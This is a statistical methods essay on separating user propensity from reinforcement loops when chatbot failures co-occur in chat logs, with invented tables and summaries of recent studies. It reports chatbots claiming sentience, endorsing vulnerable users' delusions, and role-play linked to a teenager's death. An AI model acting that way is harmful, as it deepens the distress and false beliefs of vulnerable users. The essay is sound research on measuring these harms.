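Filters can remove role-play from a study's sample, either deliberately or as a side effect. *When Chatbots Accommodate* began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145, after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. It kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, so the filtering also raised Replika's share of the sample from about 10% to 32%. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excludes WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. By Gupta and colleagues' labels, about 90% of explicit conversations are fiction, so this rule probably removes a lot of role-play.

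Excluding role-play makes sense for a study of ordinary requests, but it can discard some of the worst harm. Deng and colleagues mention a lawsuit that the parents of a 14-year-old boy brought against Character.AI after he reportedly died by suicide. He had been having emotionally charged conversations with a character modelled on Khaleesi from *Game of Thrones*. A filter for role-play would probably remove those conversations. A safer rule would keep role-play in the data and report it separately, and researchers could count a failure even inside a story if the user protests, is in crisis or shows signs of real belief.

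## What does comparing similar users with each other establish?

Measuring an association separately inside and outside fiction is a form of *stratification*. An analyst sorts conversations into *strata*, groups whose members are alike in some respect, then measures the association within each group and pools the results. If differences between the groups produced the whole association, it disappears within them. If some of it remains, a loop may be producing it, or the groups may still contain different kinds of user.

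### From separate tables to one odds ratio

The analyst first chooses the groups. In the earlier example with two kinds of user, 90,000 conversations came from people with a 1% chance of eliciting each behaviour and 10,000 from people with a 20% chance. The pooled odds ratio was 6.2, although neither behaviour affected the other. For now, we assume the analyst knows which group each conversation belongs to.

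Each group then gets its own 2 by 2 table. Let a be the number of conversations with both behaviours, b the number with only the first, c the number with only the second, d the number with neither and n the total. The group's odds ratio is ad/bc, which is 1 for both kinds of user.

The next step is to check whether the groups' odds ratios agree, usually with the Breslow–Day test. This test shows how likely differences as large as the observed ones would be if the true odds ratio were the same in every group. A behaviour can be far more common in one group than in another even when the odds ratios agree. In *Replication of recently identified systemic lupus erythematosus genetic associations*, geneticists expected gene variants to be more frequent in some collections of samples than in others, but could still pool the variants' effects if those agreed. If the odds ratios differ, a positive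 association in one group can cancel a negative one in another. *Weekend admissions may be associated with poorer recording of long-term comorbidities* warns that the pooled test may then miss real associations.

If the odds ratios agree, the *Mantel–Haenszel formula* combines them:

OR = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

Σ means the sum over all groups. For the low-rate users, ad/n is 9 × 88,209 / 90,000 and bc/n is 891 × 891 / 90,000, both about 8.8. For the high-rate users, both terms are 256. The pooled odds ratio is therefore 264.8 / 264.8 = 1, which is correct.

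The formula averages the groups' odds ratios and weights each by bc/n. The high-rate users supply a tenth of the conversations but 97% of the weight, so the result mostly describes them. A group in which the chatbot never showed behaviour A adds nothing to either sum.

Fidler and Nagelkerke (2013), in *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited*, recommend a symmetrical method like this one when neither variable is obviously the cause. Swapping A and B leaves the result unchanged, whereas logistic regression usually gives slightly different results depending on which behaviour it predicts. This symmetry suits co-occurrence, but it also means that an association within the groups does not show which behaviour, if either, causes the other.

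### Groups that still mix different users

A log doesn't record users' propensity, so any group an analyst can form will contain users who differ in it. Those differences can produce an association within the group. Statisticians call this *residual confounding*.

For example, half of the 10,000 conversations from high-rate users might come from people with a 10% chance of eliciting each behaviour, and the other half from people with a 30% chance. The average would still be 20%, and there would still be no loop.

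| Conversations | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% users (5,000) | 50 | 450 | 450 | 4,050 | 1 |
| 30% users (5,000) | 450 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 2,450 | 1 |
| Treated as one group (10,000) | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 1.44 |

An analyst who put all these users in one group would get a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio of 1.43 for the whole log. The sample is so large that chance could hardly explain this, so the analyst could easily report a small but certain loop. The Breslow–Day test wouldn't detect a difference between the groups' odds ratios, because only nine conversations in the low-rate group have both behaviours. That group's odds ratio of 1 therefore has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.5 to 1.9, which includes 1.44.

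Grouping users by their records can leave much more confounding than this. In the original example, an analyst might split users by whether the chatbot had shown behaviour A in any of their previous five conversations. About a third of the high-rate users would have a clean record by luck. They would make up less than 4% of the clean-record group, but enough to give it an odds ratio of 6.4, slightly higher than the odds ratio for all users. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the two groups, would be 2.6. With 20 previous conversations per user and a cut-off of two failures, it would fall to 1.3. A longer record therefore removes much more of the confounding, though even 20 conversations leave a false association.

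Fidler and Nagelkerke's example from real data shows that confounding can persist after adjustment. Among 1,756 American adults, the odds of having antibodies to a sexually transmitted herpes virus were 1.72 times as high for people who had ever smoked as for those who never had, although smoking doesn't transmit the virus. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, age at first sexual contact and number of partners, the odds ratio was still about 1.55. They suggest that people's social and sexual networks, which the survey didn't measure, may influence both smoking and infection.

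Smaller groups reduce residual confounding, but each group soon has too few conversations. Four levels of earlier history, ten types of request, five model versions and twelve months make 2,400 groups. If 100,000 conversations were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 42 conversations, only one of which would contain behaviour A.

The drop from the pooled to the stratified odds ratio is also a poor measure of how much of the association users explain. Odds ratios are *non-collapsible*, meaning they can change when an analyst divides the data even if there is no confounding. For example, sentience claims might be equally common in two groups of equal size. If a claim raises the chance of an endorsement from 20% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 80% in the other, the odds ratio is 4 in each. In the combined data, the chance rises from 35% to 65%, which gives an odds ratio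 of 3.4. The difference is 30 percentage points in both groups and in the combined data, so it is worth reporting alongside the odds ratio.

### What may define a group

To test whether a sentience claim leads to an endorsement, an analyst should group users by factors that were settled before the claim. *Principles of confounder selection* gives similar advice for medical studies and points out that when researchers measure all the variables at the same time, they often can't tell whether one has already affected another.

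A user's earlier conversations meet this condition. The chatbot may have contributed to failures in Monday's conversation, but those failures come before everything in Tuesday's, so they can be a common cause of two failures on Tuesday. Grouping users by their earlier conversations preserves any loop within Tuesday's conversation, but not one that runs across conversations.

Analysts can also group users by their first message, or by the type of request if they judge it from the opening. If a user asks about her tax return and the chatbot starts talking about having a soul, a label based on the whole conversation might be "philosophy". Her group would then depend on the chatbot's claims rather than on what she asked.

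The list should include model version because a model can itself cause several failures. The date is useful too, since companies may change a model without changing its name, and a popular jailbreak may circulate for only a few weeks.

Conversation length isn't a suitable variable to adjust for, and neither is distress measured after the failures began. Both may be effects of the failures, and adjusting for an effect can distort the comparison in two ways.

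### Removing part of the loop

One chatbot behaviour may lead to another by affecting the user. For example, the chatbot claims to be sentient, the user becomes distressed, and the chatbot then endorses the distressed user's beliefs. Distress is a *mediator* in this case, a step on the path from cause to effect. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers insert a sentience claim into 1,000 of 2,000 conversations at random. The claim raises the share of distressed users from 10% to 50%, and the chatbot endorses distressed users' beliefs more often than other users' beliefs.

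| Endorsements | With a sentience claim | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 200 of 500 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Calm users | 25 of 500 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All users | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |

The sentience claims caused 140 additional endorsements. The odds ratio is 3.1 across all users, but 1 within both the distressed group and the calm group. An analyst who compared only equally distressed users would wrongly conclude that the claims had no effect on endorsements.

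Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) formally defined this error in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show that it can exaggerate or reverse effects, although researchers have often assumed that it only makes them look smaller. In their simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, because it lowers the risk by discouraging smoking but raises it more by other routes. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective route, and the apparent effect rises to 13 points.

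A chatbot's claim to be sentient might make some users suspicious, so they ask sceptical questions and receive fewer endorsements. Comparing only equally sceptical users would then make sentience claims look more harmful than they are.

### Creating a false association

Adjusting for a shared effect of two behaviours (a *collider*) can make the behaviours correlate even if they are unrelated. This is Berkson's bias again, but here the analyst introduces it by sorting conversations, without excluding any users.

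In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, two failures each occur 10% of the time, independently. Both failures prolong conversations. Of the conversations with neither failure, 10% continue past 50 messages, compared with 50% of those with one and 90% of those with both. The odds ratio between the failures is 0.36 among both the long conversations and the short ones, so the Mantel–Haenszel formula also gives 0.36. An analyst would wrongly conclude that each failure helps prevent the other.

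Moore and colleagues couldn't establish whether failures prolong real conversations, but in some studies the design makes a conversation's length depend on when the chatbot fails. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric problems. The model ended each conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, or after ten turns, so a short conversation usually means an early failure.

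Ignoring length can also bias the comparison, since a longer conversation gives both failures more chances to appear. A partial solution is to compare conversations at the same number of replies. Among those that reach a twentieth reply, for instance, an analyst can check whether an endorsement is more common in that reply if the chatbot claimed sentience earlier. But this leaves out conversations that ended sooner, and an early failure may have influenced whether a conversation continued.

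The vulnerability ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study have a similar problem, because they cover whole transcripts and so may include distress that the chatbot caused. Smit and colleagues say that adjusting for such a variable helps only if it removes more bias from confounding than it introduces, and they urge extreme caution in doing so.

### Strata from a propensity score

When there are too many characteristics to form a group for every combination, researchers can summarise them in a *propensity score*, which is the estimated probability that a person with those measured characteristics belongs to one of the two groups being compared rather than the other. This is different from a user's propensity to elicit failures. People with similar scores have similar characteristics on average, so researchers can divide the scores into a few bands and compare the two groups within each band.

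Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used this method to study how vulnerable users' language changes in conversation with a chatbot. They found 1,166 people with at least 100 posts in Reddit communities about paranoia, hearing voices, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. They compared them with 27,734 people who hadn't posted in the mental health communities, taken from communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

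The propensity score was the probability of belonging to the vulnerable group. The researchers estimated it from each person's number of posts, 74 measures of word use and a numerical summary of what the posts were about. They tried dividing the scores into three to ten bands, settled on seven, and dropped one that had too few comparison users. The other six contained 18,596 comparison users and all 1,166 vulnerable users.

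To check the match, they calculated the *standardised mean difference* for each characteristic, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Its average across all characteristics fell from 0.30 before matching to 0.10 afterwards. Matching made the groups much more alike in what the researchers measured, but they may still have differed in sleep, loneliness or anything else missing from the posts.

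The study simulated these people instead of having them talk to a chatbot. A small version of GPT-5 used five of a person's posts to write replies in that person's style, for 34 turns, to GPT-5 or to one of two small open models. Word use in the imitations correlated more strongly with the posts of the person being imitated (0.75 to 0.80 on average) than with those of a random person in the same band (0.61 to 0.70). A second program scored the simulated users' messages from 0 to 1 for resemblance to delusion-related posts.

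In conversations with GPT-5, the scores rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the imitations of vulnerable users and fell by 0.013 for the others. The two open models gave similar results.

The gap is limited evidence because the scoring program learned from posts in the same communities that defined the groups, so it may partly measure topic. Its scores are also noisy. In the paper's example conversations, a vulnerable user's opening line about an imagined life that felt more real than this one scored 0.42, while a comparison user's remark about somebody's big paycheck scored 0.45. By the eighth turn, the comparison user was offering to tailor sales packages if the chatbot would share its buyer's profile. That sounds more like a chatbot than a person, and this kind of drift could lower the scores regardless of what the real chatbot wrote. Some of the comparison conversations also came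 from existing chat logs, including WildChat, so the two groups may differ in more than vulnerability.

The rise in vulnerable users' scores also seems less stable than the main result suggests. Without matching, their scores hardly changed with GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn) and rose more slowly with the other models than they did with matching. Matching removed only comparison users, so on its own it shouldn't have changed the vulnerable users' average. Perhaps the two analyses used different samples, since the study's 3,500 conversations can't have covered everyone.

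In another version of the experiment, the chatbot received the user's latest score and an instruction to respond accordingly. When one simulated user wrote that forum moderators were secretly targeting them, the ordinary chatbot called this alarming and asked what other signs they had noticed. The informed chatbot said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation usually works. With informed chatbots, the vulnerable users' scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The simulated users were of the same kind as before, so the change came from the chatbot, as expected if there is a loop.

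### When vulnerability strengthens the loop

Vulnerability and a loop can both contribute to co-occurrence. A vulnerable user may elicit more sentience claims and also react more strongly to each one. Vulnerability would then be both a confounder and an *effect modifier*, a factor that changes the size of an effect. In the invented log below, sentience claims cause endorsements much more often when the user is vulnerable.

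| Conversations | Endorsements with a claim | Endorsements without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users (10,000) | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) | 1,400 of 7,000 (20%) | 4 |
| Other users (90,000) | 54 of 1,800 (3%) | 1,764 of 88,200 (2%) | 1.5 |
| All (100,000) | 1,554 of 4,800 (32%) | 3,164 of 95,200 (3%) | 13.9 |

Both behaviours appear in 1,554 conversations. If claims had no effect, 636 conversations would still contain both, mostly because vulnerable users elicit both behaviours more often. The loop accounts for the other 918, and 900 of those involve vulnerable users. Most of the loop's effect depends on who the user is, so it makes little sense to attribute the cluster to users or the loop alone.

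The Mantel–Haenszel formula gives a pooled odds ratio of 3.7 for this log, which is fairly close to the odds ratio for vulnerable users but far from the one for the others. The Breslow–Day test would easily detect this difference, and the analyst should then report the two odds ratios separately. Even if the odds ratios were the same, the groups could face different risks. With an odds ratio of 2, a 1% risk becomes about 2% and a 20% risk becomes about 33%, so stopping the first failure would prevent far more harm in the group with the 20% risk.

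Shimgekar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since scores rose alongside ordinary chatbot replies only for the imitations of vulnerable users. But the researchers didn't report how comparison users responded to the informed chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot's manner matters more for vulnerable users or equally for everyone.

Weilnhammer and colleagues measured the chatbots' conduct directly, using simulated users who each had one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Another model rated how concerning the replies were across 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The ratings rose as conversations went on, and faster with simulated psychosis and mania than with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Replies to simulated healthy users with the same six aims were rated less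 concerning. An earlier simulation in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) varied users' initial paranoia over ten turns with GPT-4o-mini. The user's and the chatbot's beliefs amplified each other.

The faster rise doesn't prove that the loop was stronger. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the model playing the user to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. That model may have pushed harder as the conversation went on, and a manic character may have given it more material to use. The chatbot also mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means no concerning behaviour, and its scores stayed low with every kind of simulated user. So a user's vulnerability was not enough to produce the failures with a chatbot that rarely started behaving in concerning ways.

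Real logs would allow a better test if they linked conversations by user. An analyst could rate each user's vulnerability from their opening messages or earlier conversations, then compare how much more common endorsements are after a sentience claim among vulnerable users and among the rest. However, the vulnerable group probably contains a wider range of propensities. That alone could give it a higher odds ratio than the other group, as with the mixture of 10% and 30% users, and this would look just like a stronger loop.

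## How do mixed-effects models separate user propensity from reinforcement?

Sorting users into groups always puts some dissimilar users together, and smaller groups contain fewer conversations. A *mixed-effects model* instead gives each user their own rate of each behaviour. It estimates how much those rates vary between users, and how much more often one behaviour follows another than the user's rates would predict.

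### The model, one term at a time

Let y(k) be 1 if a reply shows behaviour k and 0 if it doesn't. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the odds that y(k) is 1, called the *log-odds*. Adding a number to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so adding 0.7 roughly doubles them.

If all users and conversations were alike, each behaviour would need only a baseline:

log-odds = β(k)

A baseline of −4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Users differ, so user i gets a term for each behaviour:

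log-odds = β(k) + u(k,i)

The u terms are *random effects*. The model assumes that they come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean of zero, and estimates its spread. It also estimates how the terms for different behaviours correlate, which measures shared propensity. The correlation is positive if users with a high term for sentience claims also tend to have a high term for endorsements of delusions.

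One person's conversations also differ from each other, so conversation j gets its own terms:

log-odds = β(k) + u(k,i) + v(k,i,j)

The v terms capture anything that raises or lowers a behaviour throughout one conversation, such as a role-play, a pasted jailbreak or a bad night. A correlation between the v terms for two behaviours reflects circumstances that affect both. In the earlier example of the man and his ship's computer, the evenings with Mara would have high v terms for both romance and sentience claims, while his questions about tax would not.

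The last part looks back one reply:

log-odds = β(k) + u(k,i) + v(k,i,j) + Σ γ(k,m) × y(m) in the previous reply

The sum covers every behaviour m, including k itself. Each γ is the change in the log-odds of behaviour k when the previous reply showed behaviour m. These lagged coefficients may reflect reinforcement.

Comparing the same user's conversations separates lasting propensity from the other two sources of clustering, shared circumstance and lagged effects. Distance between replies within a conversation helps to separate those two, because shared circumstance links replies however far apart they are, whereas a lagged effect fades. With a baseline of −4 and a γ of 0.9 for the effect of sentience claims on later ones, a claim raises the chance of another from 1.8% to 4.3% in the next reply, but only to 1.9% in the one after that.

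Real reinforcement may not fade so quickly, because a chatbot's claim stays in the text from which it generates all its later replies. The v term would absorb much of this lasting effect, and an analyst would then attribute it to circumstance. The analyst can add a predictor for whether the behaviour has appeared at any earlier point in the conversation, but the effect of this predictor is harder to separate from v.

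Leaving out the user terms makes reinforcement look too strong. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) estimates how much working in one year raises the chance of working in the next. A model that ignored lasting differences between people gave an effect about twice as large as one that allowed for them.

### Reading a set of estimates

Suppose an analyst fits the model to a large log and gets these invented estimates.

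| | Sentience claims | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Standard deviation of user terms | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of conversation terms | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect of a sentience claim in the previous reply | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Effect of an endorsement in the previous reply | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The user terms for the two behaviours have a correlation of 0.6, and the conversation terms have a correlation of 0.5.

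A user one standard deviation above average for sentience claims has 3.3 times the typical odds of getting one. Because the correlation is 0.6, that user's expected term for endorsements is 0.6 standard deviations above average, which gives 1.8 times the typical odds of an endorsement. For conversations, the corresponding figures are 2.2 and 1.5 times the typical odds.

A sentience claim in the previous reply multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5. For a typical user, this raises the chance from 1.8% to 2.7%. For a user whose endorsement term is 2, it raises the chance from 12% to 17%, so the same coefficient adds about six times as many endorsements per claim. In the other direction, an endorsement multiplies the odds of a sentience claim by only 1.1. If the estimates are precise, they suggest that sentience claims lead to endorsements more than the reverse, which a symmetrical odds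 ratio can't show.

The estimates also give the share of variance that lies between users. One convention for yes-or-no outcomes treats each outcome as the result of a hidden continuous tendency whose remaining variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses this convention to compare code repositories. For endorsements, the users' share is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.64 + 3.29), or about 20%, ignoring the lagged effects.

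A lagged coefficient may not reflect reinforcement, because other things can also link neighbouring replies. A user may become more agitated over ten minutes for reasons of their own, which a constant v can't capture. Moore and colleagues also gave their labelling model the preceding messages, so a blatant sentience claim might make it more likely to mark the next reply too. Labelling each reply without its context would remove this problem but would probably make the labels less accurate in other ways.

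### Users with few conversations

If one of a user's two conversations contains a sentience claim, that user's observed rate is 50%. If the average user's rate is 5%, this user's true rate is very probably much lower than 50%. A mixed-effects model therefore pulls each user's estimate towards the average. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, is stronger for users with less data.

A simple version adds imaginary conversations to each user's data, with claims occurring at the average rate. In the table below, every user gets 20, one of which contains a claim.

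| Conversations with a claim | Observed rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 28% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 46% |

The pull toward the average is weaker when users differ more, because the average is then a less reliable guide to any one user. The model adds the equivalent of only a few imaginary conversations when users differ widely, and many when they are similar.

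Moore and colleagues used this arithmetic for pairs of behaviours rather than for users. When they estimated how often one behaviour followed another within three messages, they added two imaginary cases at the baseline rate. With a baseline of 34%, a behaviour that followed in three cases out of three would be estimated at 74%, and one that followed in 300 out of 300 at 99.6%. They fixed the number of imaginary cases at two, so the adjustment matters only for rare pairs.

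Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it is least reliable for new users with unusually high rates. A company that used these estimates to find at-risk users would be slow to notice someone whose first three conversations had all gone badly.

### When reinforcement differs between users

The model so far gives every user the same γ. A *random slope* lets γ vary between users. It adds a term w(i) to the coefficient for user i, and the model estimates the spread of these terms. If the effect of sentience claims on endorsements averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a claim multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.5 for a user one standard deviation above the average and by about 0.9 for a user one standard deviation below it. About a fifth of users would get fewer endorsements after a claim.

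The slopes can correlate with the user terms. A positive correlation would mean that users who already get many endorsements also react more strongly to sentience claims, as would happen if vulnerability strengthened the loop. The model can detect this without vulnerability ratings, but it can't show what the users with strong reactions have in common.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, fitted random slopes to data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants' feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by an average of 0.15 points a day. Judging by the published standard errors, individual slopes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so around three in ten people probably felt less close as the days passed, which the average alone would not show. However, these slopes describe change over days, not reactions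 to a failure.

Slopes on earlier outcomes are harder to estimate. *Identification and estimation of dynamic random coefficient models* (2025) notes that most research on effects that vary between individuals with few observations each has left out lagged outcomes. With short histories, a user who reacts strongly to a claim looks much like one who happened to have two failures in a row.

### When vulnerable users see more of both

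A standard random-effects model assumes that the user terms are unrelated to the predictors. This assumption fails if vulnerable users see more sentience claims and also get more endorsements for other reasons. The joint model partly corrects for this because it treats sentience claims as an outcome too and lets the two user terms correlate. A model of endorsements alone, with sentience claims as an ordinary predictor, lacks this correction.

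In the invented log below, vulnerable users and other users contribute equal numbers of replies. A sentience claim raises the chance of an endorsement in the next reply by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| | Share of replies that follow a claim | Endorsements after a claim | Endorsements after other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Other users | 5% | 10% | 5% |

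An analyst who ignores users would see endorsements in 28% of the replies that follow a claim and 13% of the rest, an apparent effect of 15 points. A model with a random term for each user but no measure of vulnerability would estimate an effect between 5 and 15 points, because it shrinks the vulnerable users' terms towards the average. The terms then account for only part of these users' high rate, and the model attributes some of the remainder to the sentience claims. The more replies each user contributes, the less the model shrinks the terms and the closer the estimate comes to 5 points.

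The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a remedy in 1978, which is to add each user's average of the predictor to the model. Here, that is the share of the user's replies that follow a sentience claim. The regression, on the probability scale for simplicity, becomes

chance of an endorsement = constant + β × (claim in the previous reply) + δ × (user's average) + user term

*Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses* (2026) explains that β is then the *within effect* and β + δ is the *between effect*. In the example, β is 0.05, the true effect of a claim. The between effect compares the two types of user. Vulnerable users get endorsements in 27% of replies and the others in about 5%, a difference of nearly 22 points. The share of replies that come after a claim differs by 35 points between the two types. Dividing the first difference by the second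 gives a between effect of 0.62. A between effect so much larger than the within effect suggests that users differ in ways the predictor doesn't cause.

The between effect can itself be of interest. *GMM-lev estimation and individual heterogeneity* (2023) argues that researchers should treat the gap as a finding rather than a nuisance. It gives permanent unemployment as an example of a between measure and temporary unemployment as an example of a within measure. But the between effect may include some reinforcement. If months of sentience claims have made a user prone to eliciting endorsements, the model will count that as a difference between users.

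In a linear model, Mundlak's remedy gives the same estimate of β as a method that removes user terms by comparing each user only with themselves. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023) notes that the linear version remains reliable even if the user terms don't depend linearly on the averages. *Treatment effects beyond the mean using GAMLSS* (2018) recommends the same remedy for nonlinear models, but there the model assumed for the user terms has to be approximately correct.

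In chat logs, a user's average over a whole conversation includes sentience claims that the endorsement may have caused. As with stratification, it is safer to compute the average from the user's earlier conversations, although using only a few of them leaves some confounding.

### The first reply in the log

The lagged part of the model uses the previous reply, but the first reply in a log has none before it. Users with high propensity are more likely to have a failure in that first reply. If an analyst starts with the second reply and treats the first as given without accounting for this, the estimate of reinforcement will include some of their propensity. Econometricians call this the *initial conditions problem*.

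In the earlier example with two kinds of user, a failure in one reply seemed to raise the chance of failure in the next by 11.5 percentage points, although the true effect was zero. If the log contains only two replies per user, a model that assumes the first reply is unrelated to the user term attributes that whole gap to the lagged effect. The error shrinks with longer logs because they provide more information about each user.

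Heckman proposed giving the first outcome its own equation, with a user term that can correlate with the user term in the main equation. In 2005 the economist Jeffrey Wooldridge suggested a simpler method, which adds the first outcome to the model as a predictor of the user term, much as Mundlak adds the average. Both methods require assumptions about how the first outcome and the user's propensity are related. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) points out that the data alone can't determine this relationship, and that a wrong assumption can seriously bias the result.

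Chat logs have an advantage over most economic data because they can record a conversation from its start, while survey data usually begin partway through people's careers. In a new conversation, only the user's opening message and any hidden instructions precede the first reply, so the lagged terms are zero. The analyst can therefore model that reply using only the baseline, the user term and the conversation term.

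The advantage disappears if something carries over from one conversation to the next. Some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied caused this deliberately, by writing coded messages to move "their" chatbot into new conversations. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into successive conversations, revising it along the way.

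Akbulut and colleagues tested carry-over by randomly assigning some participants to a chatbot that received summaries of the previous days' conversations and others to one that retained nothing. Feelings of closeness rose at about the same rate in both groups, so people carried them from one day to the next even when the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Personal disclosures did seem to increase faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with about 0.16 without it, although this result was exploratory.

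When one conversation affects the next, an analyst can add lagged terms for the user's previous conversation as well as the previous reply. This brings back the initial conditions problem, because the first conversation in the log is rarely the user's first.

### A vicious cycle that mostly disappeared

Psychologists use a similar model, the *cross-lagged panel model*, for people measured on several occasions. It predicts each of two quantities from both quantities on the previous occasion. If depression predicts later pain and pain predicts later depression, the two seem to reinforce each other. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong if some people have lastingly higher levels of either quantity than others. Researchers may then infer an influence that doesn't exist, misjudge which quantity has the stronger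 influence, or even get an influence's sign wrong.

Their alternative adds random intercepts. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* writes each measurement as a sum of three parts:

x(i,t) = μ(t) + B(i) + W(i,t)

Here μ(t) is the average across all participants on occasion t, B(i) is person i's lasting difference from that average, and W(i,t) is the remainder on that occasion. The lagged effects connect only the W terms. If a woman's chatbot usually claims sentience in 30% of its replies and does so in 40% one week, the model tests whether the extra 10 percentage points predict more endorsements than usual for her the following week.

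B serves as the user term u. Unlike the model for single replies, this one needs a score for each person on a series of occasions, so an analyst would have to summarise the logs by day or week. That loses the order of events within a conversation, where much of the reinforcement would occur.

*Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* fitted both versions of the model to data from the same patients. In the older model, pain predicted later depression and depression predicted later pain, with standardised effects of 0.079 and 0.078. Adding random intercepts reduced these effects to 0.019 and 0.009, neither clearly different from zero, and the newer model fitted the data much better. Lasting levels of pain and depression had a correlation of 0.39, so patients with more pain tended to be more depressed, but there was little sign that a bad spell of one brought on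 the other. Lasting differences between patients can therefore produce most of an apparent cycle in real data, though chatbot loops may not disappear in the same way.

Random intercepts remove only effects that stay constant over time. Even a stable trait such as gender can distort the result if its influence changes over time, according to *Re‐Examination of the Reciprocal Relation Between Intrinsic Motivation and Competence Beliefs*. A temporary state that affects both measured variables and lasts from one occasion to the next is a greater problem. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, such a state tends to produce false lagged effects.

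A user might be in crisis in 10% of weeks, with a 70% chance that a crisis continues into the following week. In crisis weeks, the chatbot has a 50% chance of claiming sentience and a 50% chance of endorsing a delusion. In other weeks, both chances are 5%. Neither behaviour affects the other. The chatbot then endorses a delusion in 22% of weeks that follow a week with a sentience claim and in 8% of weeks that follow one without. All of these weeks belong to the same person, so a user term can't explain the gap.

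The model for single replies has the same weakness if a user's bad week spans several conversations, because it normally assumes that the user's conversation terms are unrelated. Adding a term for each week of each user would help. For states that last less than a week, the analyst has to measure the user's state or run an experiment.

### Wider margins around the same estimate

Many studies of chat logs leave user terms out of their models and instead report *clustered standard errors*. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if replies were independent, but 100 replies to one user provide less information about users in general than 100 replies to different users. If each user contributes 100 replies and any two replies to the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an overall rate is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be if replies were independent. The correct standard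 error is therefore 3.3 times the ordinary one, and clustering corrects for this.

Clustering standard errors by user doesn't change the estimate. In the example with vulnerable users, the analyst who ignored users found an effect of 15 points when the true effect was 5. Clustering might widen an interval of 14 to 16 to about 12 to 18, but it would still be centred on 15. Collecting data from more users would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 5.

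Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether people stop writing after a chatbot refuses a request. He compared near-identical first messages that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 main comparisons, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. But for GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. Clustering by user gave a 95% interval from −5.9 to 22.2, which includes zero, but the estimate remained positive. He notes that clustering can't correct for one of a user's conversations influencing another.

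The choice between the two methods depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) used a random term for each participant because clustered standard errors wouldn't have shown how much of the variation came from differences between participants.

### How much do users vary in chatbot studies?

Recent studies with repeated users have mostly measured ratings, and the share of variance that they assign to users ranges widely.

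| Study | What it measured | Share of variance between users |
|---|---|---|
| *Generating Clinical Vignettes* | Quality of generated patient descriptions | 8% |
| *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* | Empathy of a language model's messages | 23% |
| *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* | Most other ratings of the same messages | 54% to 82% |
| *Tailored to you* | Closeness to the chatbot | roughly 80% |

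The last figure is an estimate from the standard errors and effect sizes that Akbulut and colleagues published. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), the highest share was for how scared people felt, and the researchers suggest that empathy may depend more on the particular message. The 8% comes from 100 people who each rated about 17 descriptions, and it mainly reflects how strict the raters were.

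These figures do not measure how much users differ in the failures they elicit. Two people can rate the same reply differently, so a high share may reflect how they use the scale. Still, a share near 80% for closeness suggests that lasting differences between people can account for most of the variation in some reactions to chatbots. This is a reason to expect large user terms where failures depend on attachment.

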